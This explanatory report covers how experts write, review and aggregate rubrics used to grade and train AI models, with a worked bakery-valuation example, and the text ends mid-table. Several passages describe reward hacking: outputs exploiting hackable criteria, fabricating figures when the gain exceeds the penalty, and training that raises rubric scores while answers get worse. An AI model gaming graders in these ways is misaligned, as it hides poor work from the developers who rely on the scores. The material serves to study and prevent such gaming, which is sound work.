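# Rubric-based grading of AI outputs by experts in coding, science, finance and long tasks

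## What is a rubric, and why do experts write them for AI models?

A rubric is a list of criteria, usually weighted, for scoring the output on a task. Teachers have long used rubrics to mark essays and science projects. In recent years, AI developers have adopted them for language models, first for testing and then for training. They pay professionals in finance, law, medicine and other fields to write the criteria.

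Take a small task from finance. A family-owned bakery produced $2 million in free cash flow last year (the cash left after running costs and investment). Its owner expects that sum to grow by 2% a year indefinitely, and a prospective buyer wants a return of 10% a year. The model has to write a one-page memo telling the buyer what the business is worth. An analyst might write this rubric for it:

| Criterion | Weight |
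|---|---|
| Values the business at about $25.5 million | 4 |
| Shows how the value changes if growth or the required return is different | 3 |
| Discusses what the owner's departure would do to the business | 1 |
| States no fact about the bakery that the task did not supply | 2 |

The $25.5 million comes from a standard formula that divides next year's cash flow, $2.04 million, by 0.08, the required return minus the growth rate. Anyone who knows the formula can check the result, but knowing to ask for the second criterion takes experience. With growth of 3% instead of 2%, the same formula gives about $29.4 million, so a buyer who sees a single figure does not know how much of the price depends on one guess. The person or system that applies the rubric, called the grader, judges the memo on each criterion. A memo that meets every criterion except the second earns 7 points out of 10.

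*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines a rubric as a set of pairs, each with a plain-language statement and a non-zero weight. The weight can be negative, to take points away for undesired behavior.

### Where the reward comes from

Much of the demand for rubrics comes from reinforcement learning, a way of training a model by trial and error. The model in training, which researchers call the policy, receives a prompt and produces an output, such as a memo or a change to a program. The output earns a number, the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy's internal parameters so that outputs with high rewards become more likely and outputs with low rewards less likely, and the cycle repeats over thousands of prompts. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language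 Models*, give the quantity that training typically maximizes as

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model).

The KL term (for Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy has drifted from a reference model, usually the policy before this training began, and β sets the penalty for drifting. Training moves the policy toward outputs that get higher rewards, whether or not the reward tracks anything useful.

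Before rubrics, the number had two main sources. One is human preference. People choose the better of two outputs for the same prompt, and developers fit a second model, the reward model, to many such choices. The reward model can then predict a reward for outputs that nobody has judged. Chatbots learned to be helpful and polite largely this way. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, note that reward models tend to overfit superficial patterns, such as an answer's length, its formatting or the biases of the people who chose, and that they need large volumes of comparisons. Shan and Shao add that a single number doesn't show why one answer beat another.

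The other source is the verifiable reward, which an automatic check computes. The reward is 1 if the program passes its test suite or the answer matches the known one, and 0 otherwise. Verifiable rewards work well in mathematics and programming. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), the Chinese version of a report from The Verge and New York Magazine, explains that the method is hard to extend to other fields because no objective test can settle whether a financial analysis or a piece of advertising copy is good, whereas a model can check for itself whether code compiles and prints the right text.

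The bakery memo shows the problem with both methods. An automatic check can confirm the $25.5 million figure, but it would give full marks to a memo that contained nothing else. A preference comparison would cover the whole memo, but an annotator without financial training may well choose the longer and more polished of two memos, and the reward model would then learn to favor length and polish.

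There is even less to check in a research plan, because the experiment has not happened yet. Its worst fault may be a missing control group, which a specialist would notice at once and a general reader would not. A code change can pass every test and still be hard to maintain, because tests only check what the program does now. For example, if the change copies the same logic into five files, the next programmer who needs to alter that logic has to find and edit all five.

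Expert comparisons would help in all of these cases, and some people defend comparative judgement, in which a grader only says which of two outputs is better. But for each comparison, an expert has to read two long documents and gives only a choice, without reasons. With a rubric, the expert writes down the reasons once, and other people or a model can then apply them to any number of outputs.

Gunjal and colleagues describe rubrics as a middle ground between verifiable rewards and preference rankings. They note that a verifiable reward is a special case of a rubric, with one criterion, a weight of 1 and an automatic verdict. The bakery rubric covers most of the range between verifiable rewards and preference rankings. Its first criterion is close to an automatic check, while the third leaves the grader to decide how much discussion is enough. The grader therefore still has to use some judgement,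 and how much depends on how the criteria are worded.

### Kinds of rubric, and how they reached AI

Educational researchers distinguish analytic rubrics, which score each criterion separately, from holistic rubrics, which give one overall judgement. According to Aich and colleagues, holistic rubrics are faster to apply, while analytic rubrics are more informative. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) adds a finer type, called atomic, in which every criterion is a minimal statement that an output either meets or fails. The bakery rubric is atomic. A holistic version would ask for one mark out of ten for the whole memo.

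In education, strictly speaking, a rubric describes several levels of performance for each criterion, from weak to strong, and a list of yes-or-no points is a checklist. AI researchers use "rubric" for both, and many of their rubrics are weighted checklists.

Rubrics also differ in how widely they apply. A general rubric fits a whole family of tasks ("supports the valuation with evidence"), whereas a task-specific rubric names the facts or steps that one particular output must contain. Teachers have good reason to prefer general rubrics, because they can hand them out before students start writing, while a task-specific rubric would give away the answers. That reason largely disappears in training, where the model being trained sees the prompt and only the grader sees the rubric. Gunjal and colleagues found that a fixed list of generic criteria worked worse as a reward than rubrics made for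 each prompt, because it missed what each prompt required. However, task-specific rubrics take more work, since someone has to produce a new one for every task.

Schools were enthusiastic about rubrics decades ago. ASCD's *What's Wrong—and What's Right—with Rubrics* (1997), a magazine article for educators, begins "Rubrics are all the rage these days" but warns that flaws made many of them "almost worthless".

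Chen and colleagues trace the idea of a rubric in AI through the evaluation of language models. Until about 2023, most evaluation relied on overall impressions and preference scores. Constitutional AI (2022) and G-Eval (2023) helped make the standards explicit. In Constitutional AI, a model critiques outputs against a fixed set of written principles, called a constitution. In G-Eval, a language model scores text on several named qualities. Shan and Shao treat a constitution and a task-specific rubric as the same kind of object, except that the constitution is written before its writer sees any particular prompt.

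The success of verifiable rewards in mathematics and coding then drew attention to tasks that no automatic check could cover. HealthBench (2025), a benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations, applied the task-specific approach to medicine. Physicians wrote the detailed rubrics used to score a model's replies. In the same year, Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics of this kind as a reward for training. By 2026, Shan and Shao had tabulated 19 methods, including some for agents that use tools and some for images or audio.

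### From recruitment to a graded output

An expert's knowledge passes through several intermediaries before it reaches a model, and the best public accounts of this process come from journalists and the workers themselves. Many of these workers find the job through Mercor, a company that began as a recruitment platform and now sells training data to AI developers. According to Fortune (2026), applicants submit a form and take an interview with an AI that adapts its questions to their field. Mercor's staff then review the result.

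The report on 凤凰网 follows one recruit, a former journalist and content marketer who goes by Katya. After her interview, she agreed to a background check and to monitoring software on her computer. She then joined a channel where several hundred people were already at work. Each of them wrote a question that a user might ask a chatbot, then an ideal answer, and then a detailed list of criteria for what made it ideal. One such task took hours. Writing the answer before the criteria helps because the writer has already met the difficulties of the task and knows where a weaker answer would go wrong.

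The finished work goes to reviewers. A screenwriter whose account appears on Longreads describes typing rubrics into an online database and waiting in a round-the-clock video call to discuss a task with a reviewer. Between February and April 2026, she was hired for, then dropped from, seven projects on four platforms. Katya's managers never told her whose model she was training or what the project was for, and referred only to "the client". That secrecy may also affect the rubrics, since it is hard to decide how much weight to give a criterion without knowing who will rely on the output.

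Reviewers also have to catch contractors who secretly use AI to write their rubrics. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that OpenAI has dismissed several contractors for using AI to do their work. A developer pays for an expert's judgement because its own models lack it, so a rubric secretly taken from a chatbot defeats the purpose. By contrast, Gunjal and colleagues openly used language models to draft rubrics from reference answers, with the answers standing in for expert guidance.

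Fortune describes contractors who grade a model's financial memo or legal brief against detailed rubrics, but reinforcement learning requires too many verdicts for people to give. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 outputs for every prompt and used rubrics of 7 to 20 criteria, so a grader taking the criteria one by one would give 112 to 320 verdicts per prompt. A single pass over their set of about 20,000 medical prompts would need 2.2 to 6.4 million verdicts. The grader is therefore a judge model, a language model that receives the prompt, the output and the criteria and returns the verdicts or a score. Some papers call it a verifier.

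Developers then use the scores to test a model or to train it. Testing compares models or versions without changing them, while training uses the scores to update the model. The same rubric can be used for both, but once a developer trains on a set of tasks and rubrics, the score on that set is no longer an independent test.

The work has become an industry. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to company figures reported in The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That is roughly $130 each. Investors valued the company at $20 billion in November 2026, twice its valuation of the year before, according to Riley's *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (2026). These figures cover more than rubrics. For example, in her second project, Katya rated conversations between a chatbot and its users, many of whom seemed to be practicing their English.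 AI companies have spent billions of dollars paying professionals to define good work, according to 凤凰网, but nobody has published a count of the rubrics this has produced.

### Three routes from a rubric into training

Developers can turn a rubric into training in three ways, which differ in who grades and when.

**Experts' scores can train a reward model.** Experts apply the rubric to a sample of outputs, and the developer fits a reward model to their scores. The reward model then grades new outputs by itself during reinforcement learning. This costs little to run and works on prompts that have no rubric. However, the developer loses the separate verdicts and again gets only a number without reasons. The reward model may also grade poorly once the policy starts to write outputs unlike those in the sample. Some methods don't use experts at all. For example, OpenRubrics, which Shan and Shao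 list among the methods that train a reward model, generates its rubrics automatically.

One approach is to have a judge model apply the rubric directly throughout training. For each prompt, the policy writes several outputs, the judge model grades each one against that prompt's rubric, and the resulting score is the reward. Gunjal and colleagues used this approach. If the judge model returns a separate verdict for each criterion, a developer can see which ones an output failed. The developer can also change a criterion's wording or weight between runs. However, every training prompt needs a rubric and every output needs grading during the run, so the policy can learn from errors the judge model makes consistently.

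**Preference pairs.** The developer collects two or more outputs for the same prompt, scores them with the rubric, and labels a higher-scoring one as preferred and a lower-scoring one as rejected. An algorithm called direct preference optimization (DPO) then adjusts the policy to make the preferred output more probable relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model. Shan and Shao's table lists two methods that train this way: RLCF, which writes a checklist for each instruction, and AdaRubric, which adapts its criteria to the tasks of AI agents. All the grading can happen before training starts, and the developer can reuse the pairs. But in standard DPO a pair records only which output was preferred, so a bakery memo that scored 9 against a rival's 8 counts as much as one that scored 9 against a 2.

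## How do experts write a rubric, and how are its faults found?

All three routes reward whatever the criteria describe, so one badly worded criterion can mislead a model across thousands of outputs. Companies that sell training data rarely publish their instructions for rubric writers. Most public guidance comes from teams that build benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models. These teams largely agree on the rules for writing rubrics.

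### From a task to a list of criteria

The expert first lists what a good output must do. Some requirements are explicit in the prompt, such as the one-page limit on the bakery memo. Others are implicit: an informed reader would expect them without asking. *RubricBench* (2026), a benchmark for rubrics written by models, gives the example of a walking tour for the elderly, which needs rest breaks and accessible routes even if the prompt mentions neither. Similarly, the bakery memo must cover how the owner's departure would affect the bakery, even if the prompt doesn't ask for it.

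*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) had 182 professionals write rubrics for 1,100 tasks in finance and law. Each rubric had to cover every aspect of a perfect answer without overlapping criteria, which would penalize an output twice for one mistake. *RubricBench* required annotators to write their criteria before they saw any model's output. An expert who reads a good answer first may turn its particular features into requirements.

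Next, the expert splits compound requirements. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) includes an example in its guidelines: a criterion that requires an answer to name George Washington as the first US president and mention his two terms. If an answer does only one, one grader may pass it for being half right while another fails it. Two separate criteria remove this disagreement. The word "and" is often a sign that a criterion needs splitting.

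Each criterion must also contain the facts the grader needs. "Mentions the capital city of Canada" is a poor criterion by the same guidelines, because it leaves out Ottawa. A judge model can supply that fact itself, but it may not have last month's price of a phone contract. *LifeSearch* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of research tasks from work and everyday life, therefore had experts look up such facts and write them into the criteria. The experts also specified units, dates and tolerances. For example, if a user wants about 100 words, the criterion might accept 80 to 120.

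The wording of a criterion should leave little room for personal taste. Akyürek and colleagues required criteria to be written so that most readers would agree on whether a response meets them. "The response is accurate and detailed" fails this requirement because graders differ on how much detail is enough.

A precise criterion can be too narrow, however, so the expert has to allow for other good answers. For example, a criterion that asks for a winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Physics should list all three. Recommendations are harder because no list can cover every sensible choice. The LifeSearch guidelines tell writers to check whether the answer meets the user's constraints and compares the options properly. A criterion that names a product is optional unless the prompt required that product.

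The criteria so far are presence criteria, which reward an output for containing something. An output could meet all of them and still include a dangerous error. One remedy is an absence criterion, which rewards an output for not having a fault, like the bakery rubric's "States no fact about the bakery that the task did not supply". Another is a negative weight, which Akyürek and colleagues use, for example, to deduct points for discussing section 355 of the US tax code where it is irrelevant. In their style, the bakery criterion would read "States a fact about the bakery that the task did not supply", with a weight of −2. The grader then looks for the fault instead of having to confirm that it is absent.

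*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also uses negative weights, in rubrics for AI agents that search the web and write long reports. The penalties are for likely mistakes, such as false statements and off-topic passages. The LifeSearch rubrics have no deductions, and their writers state the desired behavior positively wherever they can.

Finally, the expert sets the weights. Akyürek and colleagues made their writers choose a level of importance before a number:

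| Level | Weight |
|---|---|
| Critically important | 8 to 10 |
| Important | 4 to 7 |
| Slightly important | 1 to 3 |
| Slightly detrimental | −1 to −3 |
| Detrimental | −4 to −7 |
| Critically detrimental | −8 to −10 |

Two experts who agree that a criterion is "important" can then differ by at most three points. Sharma and colleagues instead use weights from −5 to 5 and treat a criterion as mandatory if its weight is at least 4 or at most −4. LifeSearch uses weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

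### A bad criterion rewritten

Suppose the analyst's first draft of the bakery rubric had a single criterion worth 8 points: "The valuation is accurate, well supported and considers the main risks." This criterion describes a good memo, but two graders could easily disagree about whether a particular memo meets it.

The analyst splits it into three criteria, for the value, the support and the risks. The grader has no answer to check "accurate" against, so the analyst adds the figure of $25.5 million. A colleague objects that this figure assumes each year's cash arrives on the last day of the year, whereas a bakery takes in money every day. Many analysts assume instead that cash arrives mid-year on average, which multiplies the value by the square root of 1.10, to about $26.7 million. Both methods are defensible, so the criterion should accept either.

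The analyst replaces "well supported", which could mean almost anything, with a request for a recalculation using a different assumption. The analyst also replaces "the main risks" with the risk that matters most in a family-owned business.

| Rewritten criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Values the business at $25.4–25.6 million, or at $26.6–26.8 million if the memo assumes that cash arrives mid-year | 4 |
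| Recalculates the value by the same method for at least one other growth rate or required return (with year-end cash, 3% growth gives about $29.4 million) | 3 |
| Names at least one way the owner's departure could change the cash flow, such as lost customers or a new manager's salary | 1 |

A memo that gets both calculations right but ignores the owner's departure now earns 7 of the 8 points. Under the first draft, it could have earned 8 from a generous grader and 0 from a strict one. The drawback of the new wording is that a shrewd paragraph on flour prices, which might have earned credit for "the main risks", now earns nothing.

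### Review by other experts

*ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the chipmaker NVIDIA, gives the most detailed public account of a review. Its 38 annotators, from eight countries, wrote 80 tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. About 45% of them had a PhD and 18% an MBA, and they averaged five years of work after their last degree. Each task took one annotator 10 to 20 hours, including writing the prompt, writing the rubric and grading three models' outputs against it. Each finished rubric has 15 to 59 criteria.

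The annotators also wrote a justification for every criterion. A reviewer from the same field then recommended keeping or improving each criterion, and the rubric went back and forth between annotator and reviewer until the reviewer approved it. The reviewers marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some stage.

One example is a rubric for a physics problem about an atom with five energy levels. The reviewer found that it covered the whole line of reasoning, but several criteria used symbols and results defined only in earlier criteria. A person reading the criteria in order could have followed them, but the judge model in ProfBench receives only the output and one criterion at a time, without the original prompt, so it would not have had those definitions. The reviewer asked the annotator to put the definitions into every criterion that used them.

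Wang and colleagues take the 41.4% as a sign of strict reviewing. It also suggests that qualified people often write criteria that need more work, even after passing a test on the annotation task. The paper does not break the figure down by type of fault, and the full reviewer checklist is confidential because the data vendor considers it commercially sensitive.

Other teams add a final check after review. For PRBench, experts who had not written the rubrics marked each criterion "agree" or "disagree", and they agreed with 93.9%. That leaves about one disputed criterion per task, since the average rubric has almost 18. This check can miss omissions, because an expert can agree with every criterion without noticing that something important is missing.

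### The hours, and whether a model may write the draft

All this work takes a lot of time. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 40 hours per task for FrontierCode, a coding benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. The maintainers of well-known open-source projects, who decide which changes go into the code, wrote the benchmark's tasks and rubrics.

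| Benchmark | Tasks | Hours per task | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProfBench | 80 | 10–20 | 800–1,600 |
| LifeSearch | 203 | about 22 | over 4,500 |
| ResearchRubrics | 101 | about 28 | over 2,800 |
| FrontierCode | 150 | over 40 | over 6,000 |

The figures are not strictly comparable, because the teams include different work besides the rubrics, such as writing prompts or sample solutions. The figures for LifeSearch and ResearchRubrics are both a little over an hour per criterion.

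A benchmark can be useful with only a hundred tasks, but training needs far more. Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 20,000 medical prompts. At 22 hours per rubric, writing rubrics for all of them would take about 440,000 hours, which is more than 200 people working full time for a year. That makes it appealing to have a model write the first draft.

In *Xpertbench* (2026), a benchmark of expert-level tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro drafts a rubric from the prompt and an expert's reference answer. Experts then rewrite the criteria and set the weights, at least one other expert reviews the result, and senior experts spot-check about 30% of the tasks.

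By contrast, Wang and colleagues banned language models from every stage of annotation for ProfBench. Sharma and colleagues also had people write every criterion, to avoid anchoring, in which someone who starts from a model's list tends to stay close to it and may never think of what the model left out. According to Wang and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote both the criteria and the reference answers for an older benchmark, DeepResearch Bench, and then scored more than 97% on it, far ahead of every other model. But no expert had verified those criteria, so this result is weak evidence about drafts that experts rewrite. A better test would be to have separate groups of experts write rubrics for the same tasks, with and without a model's draft, and compare what each group missed.

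### Trying to break the rubric

Reviewers mostly check a rubric by reading its criteria. Lu and colleagues also have the rubric's author attack it, in a step they call a hack report. The author first acts as a lazy or dishonest programmer and submits a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution. The rubric is too easy to satisfy if that solution gets a passing score. The author then writes a good solution that differs from the official one, and if it fails, the rubric is too rigid. The team also uses Devin to look for new ways to cheat.

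The rewritten bakery rubric does badly on the first test, because this memo would earn all 8 points: "The bakery is worth $25.5 million. At 3% growth it would be worth $29.4 million. Some customers may leave with the owner." The memo invents no facts, but the buyer can't tell where the numbers came from. The analyst could fix this by adding a criterion that the memo show its calculation. The second test would have revealed a fault in the first version of the value criterion, which accepted only $25.5 million and would have failed a memo that used mid-year cash flows.

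After the hack report, the author writes four different solutions whose scores should be spread between 0 and 100%. If a clearly better solution gets no more points than a worse one, the rubric needs finer criteria or different weights. An experienced contributor and a Cognition researcher then review the task. Researchers also solve a random subset of the tasks themselves to check that the instructions are clear and the grading is fair.

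The four solutions are weaker evidence than they look, because the person who wrote them also wrote the rubric and knows which criteria each one should miss. The solutions show that scores can spread out, but a model's outputs may differ in ways the writer did not anticipate.

For that reason, several teams also look at how real outputs score. The guidelines in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* suggest as a rule of thumb that a model should fail about half of the criteria. A criterion that every output meets or every output fails cannot separate good outputs from bad ones. The LifeSearch team checks tasks with unusually low scores for flaws and tightens tasks that are too easy. A low score does not prove that a criterion is bad, since the task may just be hard. Tightening also brings back some of the risk that *RubricBench* avoids by hiding outputs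 from its writers, because the new criteria may fit the particular outputs the experts have just read.

With enough scored outputs, a team can check statistically whether its criteria overlap. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) compares five reasoning criteria across 210 attempts by three AI agents. If two criteria had a correlation of 1, you could predict one score exactly from the other, so one criterion would be unnecessary. The correlations ranged from 0.45 to 0.74, so every criterion added some information. But even a high correlation wouldn't prove that two criteria measure the same thing, because a strong report tends to score well on every criterion.

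### Nine ways a rubric can fail

Aich and colleagues at the data company Snorkel AI named the faults that these checks look for in a taxonomy called RIFT (Rubric Failure Taxonomy). They started with 85 rubrics, some written by people and some by models, and three experts commented on each one. GPT-5.2 grouped the first comments into candidate faults. The experts revised the list over several rounds, until they found no new faults in new rubrics.

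| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Subjective language | A summary earns 10 points for being "clear and sufficiently detailed" |
| Ungrounded verification | The totals for 30 invoices must be correct, but the rubric does not give the totals |
| Non-atomic | A single item covers whether a summary is accurate, concise and engaging |
| Missing criteria | The prompt is for a 200-word email with a subject line, and the rubric covers only tone and grammar |
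| Rigid | Code for reading a data file must use one particular library, although others work as well |
| Redundant criteria | An essay earns points for "clear writing", "clarity of prose" and being "easy to understand" |
| Hackable | A recommendation earns full marks for ten pros and ten cons, relevant or not |
| Misaligned | A haiku about winter must include five academic citations |
| Miscalibrated weighting | In a memo on whether to freeze a project, the correct filename earns 5 points and the correct recommendation earns 1 |

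Subjective language, ungrounded verification and non-atomic criteria are faults of reliability, because they lead different graders to different verdicts. The other six are faults of validity. For example, graders could agree perfectly on whether a haiku contains five citations, but the score would not measure the poem's quality.

Under these definitions, "Totals are correct" is ungrounded rather than subjective, because its meaning is clear. Criteria can also depend on each other without being redundant. For example, a program must compile before it can pass its tests, but it can compile and still fail them.

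Reviewers check for each fault differently. To find missing criteria, the reviewer lists the prompt's requirements and looks for a criterion covering each one. Both versions of the bakery rubric fail this check, because the memo has to fit on one page and no criterion covers length. To find redundant criteria, the reviewer removes one and checks whether the rubric still evaluates the same things. To test the weights, the reviewer calculates the score of an output that fails only the most important requirement. The full rubric for the memo about the freeze also gives 5 points for an error figure and 5 for clear headings, so a memo with the wrong recommendation would still score 15 out of 16.

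### Measuring whether a criterion is essential

To put numbers on such faults, Aich and colleagues borrow a statistic from the design of tests and questionnaires. C. H. Lawshe introduced the content validity ratio in the journal *Personnel Psychology* in 1975. A panel of experts votes on whether each item is essential, and the ratio for an item is

CVR = (number of "essential" votes − N/2) ÷ (N/2),

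where N is the size of the panel. It runs from −1, when nobody thinks the item is essential, to +1, when everybody does. An even split gives 0. With five panelists, the possible values are:

| "Essential" votes out of 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content validity ratio | −1 | −0.6 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |

Suppose all five panelists consider the bakery's value essential, four consider the recalculation essential, and two consider the point about the owner essential. The ratios are 1, 0.6 and −0.2, and the rubric's average is about 0.47. A criterion with a low ratio can still belong in the rubric as a useful extra with a low weight, so the ratio is more informative when compared with the weights. Aich and colleagues could make that comparison for 48 expert-written rubrics, and in 10 of them the weights tended to favor the criteria that the panel considered less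 essential.

GPT-5.5 simulated that entire panel. For each task, it made up five experts based on the instructions, each with a one-line profile, and then cast all five votes. For a review of emergency heart care, for example, the experts were a medical director, a senior paramedic, a cardiologist, a compliance officer and a documentation auditor.

Lawshe's ratio relies on each panelist bringing separate knowledge. Five profiles of one model share its training and may share its mistakes, so their unanimous vote is weaker evidence than one from five cardiologists. Aich and colleagues repeated part of their work with two Claude models and a Gemini model in place of GPT-5.5 and got similar results. That rules out a quirk of one model, but only a comparison with human panels could show whether practicing experts would vote the same way.

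### Planting faults on purpose

Aich and colleagues then tested whether such measurements can reveal what is wrong with a rubric. They took 60 rubrics written by human experts, half for professional work products and half for command-line tasks. They planted eight of the nine types of fault in these rubrics, one type at a time, and tested the ninth, miscalibrated weighting, separately. A Claude Sonnet model introduced every planted fault except missing criteria, for which simple code deleted criteria from the rubric.

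Adding each of eight faults to half of the criteria in each of 60 rubrics produced 480 corrupted versions. Adding each fault to a quarter and to three-quarters of the criteria in 15 of those rubrics produced another 240, for a total of 720. GPT-5.5 then scored every version on 17 signals, including the average content validity ratio, the number of criteria and the amount of duplication.

Each fault affected the signals differently. Hackable criteria lowered the average content validity ratio the most, by about 0.7 when half the criteria were corrupted. Redundant and missing criteria mainly changed the length of the list. Ungrounded verification barely changed any single signal, because a criterion like "the totals are correct" looks just as essential as one that states the correct totals.

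Merging criteria makes a rubric harder to grade consistently, but it raised the average relevance of the criteria, since a merged criterion relates to more of the task. Training a model to write rubrics with high average relevance would therefore teach it to merge criteria.

Aich and colleagues fitted a simple statistical classifier to the signals from the 480 half-corrupted rubrics and tested it on tasks left out of the fitting. It identified the planted fault in 75.0% of cases, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. It mostly confused subjective language with ungrounded verification, and rigid criteria with misaligned ones. If each of these pairs counts as one fault, its accuracy rises to 89.4%. Claude Opus 4.8, asked to identify the fault by reading the rubrics directly, reached 56.7%. It did not identify the fault in any of the 60 rubrics with ungrounded verification.

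However, the classifier had an advantage in this comparison. It had learned from labelled examples, and its input was the change in each signal from the clean original to the corrupted version, whereas Claude saw only the task and one rubric. Claude also had to judge the 60 clean rubrics, and it recognized only 18% of them as sound. On the corrupted rubrics alone, Claude's accuracy works out to about 61%, which narrows the gap from 18 points to about 14.

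Rubric writers also have no fault-free original to compare with. Aich and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, writers would need norms from many rubrics to tell whether a signal's value is unusually low. Real rubrics can also have several faults at once, and these can be subtler than the ones a model inserts on request. The experiment shows that most of these faults have a measurable effect, but the classifier cannot yet replace a reviewer or a hack report.

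## How do verdicts on single criteria become one score?

After a grader has judged every criterion, a formula combines the verdicts into one score, a step researchers call aggregation. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) treats the choice of formula as separate from the choice of weights, because developers can pair any set of weights with any formula. The same verdicts on the same memo can produce a score of 69%, 58% or 0.

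A new version of the bakery rubric has five criteria. A model writes a memo valuing the bakery but doesn't subtract the growth rate from the required return. It therefore divides next year's cash flow by 0.10 instead of 0.08 and gets $20.4 million, a fifth too low.

| Criterion | Weight | True of the memo? |
|---|---|---|
| Values the business at about $25.5 million | +5 | No |
| Recalculates the value, by the memo's own method, for another growth rate or required return | +3 | Yes |
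| Shows the calculation behind the value | +2 | Yes |
| Names an effect of the owner's departure | +2 | Yes |
| States a fabricated figure about the bakery | −4 | No |

### The weighted share, with and without penalties

If a rubric has only positive weights, the usual score is the weighted share of criteria met:

score = Σ wᵢvᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, vᵢ is 1 if its statement is true of the output and 0 if not, and Σ means the sum over all criteria. The memo earns 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 of the 12 positive points.

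Negative weights raise the question of what to divide by. For their main results, Akyürek and colleagues subtract any penalties from the points earned and divide by the positive points alone:

score = Σ wᵢvᵢ ÷ (sum of the positive weights).

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, instead give credit for every penalty that an output avoids:

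score = (positive weights of criteria met + sizes of penalties avoided) ÷ Σ |wᵢ|,

where |wᵢ| is the size of a weight without its sign. The two formulas give these scores:

| Output | Dividing by positive points | Crediting avoided penalties |
|---|---|---|
| The memo | 7/12 = 58% | 11/16 = 69% |
| The same memo with a fabricated figure | 3/12 = 25% | 7/16 = 44% |
| A blank page | 0/12 = 0% | 4/16 = 25% |
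| Nothing but a fabricated figure | −4/12 = −33% | 0/16 = 0% |

Crediting avoided penalties keeps every score between 0 and 100%, but a blank page scores 25% because it contains no fabricated figures. Dividing by the positive points makes the score depend on wording. If the analyst rewrote the penalty as "States no fabricated figure", with a weight of +4, the memo's score would rise from 7/12 to 11/16 although the memo had not changed. Crediting avoided penalties gives 11/16 with either wording. Akyürek and colleagues use an equivalent formula to compare models on separate categories of criteria. Some of these categories contain only penalties, so they have no positive points to divide by.

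For a single task, both formulas rank outputs in the same order, because the one that credits avoided penalties just adds 4 to the points and divides by 16 instead of 12. Mahmoud and colleagues trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several outputs for the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward and divides by the standard deviation, so both formulas give the same result. The choice of formula does change benchmark averages, because crediting avoided penalties raises every score below 100%, most of all where penalties are heavy and scores are low.

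A floor at zero breaks this equivalence. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes the standard training reward as the points earned divided by the positive points available, with negative results raised to 0. Under that rule, a memo that has earned no points loses none for fabricated figures. Akyürek and colleagues apply the floor only to a model's average over all tasks. *MA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of operational planning, has no floor, because a floor would hide the behavior that negative criteria are meant to catch.

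Negative criteria are also easy to score backwards, because a pass can mean either that the output made the mistake or that it avoided it. The MA-Bench team had to correct this polarity for 13 negative criteria. If the polarity were reversed, the bakery memo would lose 4 points for being honest.

### What a weighted sum lets an output trade away

Both formulas add up points, so an output can make up for any missed criterion by meeting others. The bakery memo gets wrong the one number the buyer asked for and still earns more than half the points. Akyürek and colleagues define a critically important criterion as one that a response must meet to address the prompt adequately, but a response that misses even a criterion with a weight of 10 loses only that criterion's share of the total.

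Three of the memo's points are for a recalculation that uses the same faulty formula and so repeats the error. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) objects that a plain weighted sum treats the rubric as an unordered checklist, and proposes adjusting the score with a graph of the dependencies between criteria.

A penalty can be smaller than the points gained by incurring it. Suppose the model invents a survey showing that growth would fall to 1% without the owner, then recalculates the value at 1%. If the memo would otherwise have met neither the recalculation criterion nor the one about the owner, the fabrication gains 5 points and loses 4. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) addresses this by having a judge model raise the weights of absence criteria. The judge is instructed to make the penalty for breaking one at least as large as the output's possible gain from the extra content. The bakery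 penalty would then have to be at least 5.

Criteria with equal weights can still affect the score unequally if the judge model scores each one by degree instead of yes or no. Suppose it gives 0.9 to outputs that meet one criterion and 0.2 to those that fail it, but 0.6 and 0.4 on another. Meeting the first criterion then adds 0.7 times its weight to the score, while meeting the second adds only 0.2 times its weight. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* identifies this problem even in judges that correctly tell met criteria from unmet ones. Strict yes-or-no verdicts avoid it but produce many ties, because four equally weighted criteria, for example, allow only five possible scores.

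A rubric can limit trading by grouping related criteria and awarding a group's points only if the output meets all of them. If the bakery value and its calculation form a group worth 7 points, and the recalculation and the owner's departure form another worth 5, the memo earns 5/12, or 42%, ignoring the penalty.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested such groups in training. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on medical prompts. A judge model then scored its answers on physician-written criteria that the training had not used:

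| Reward used in training | Score on the physicians' criteria |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 25.3 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 |

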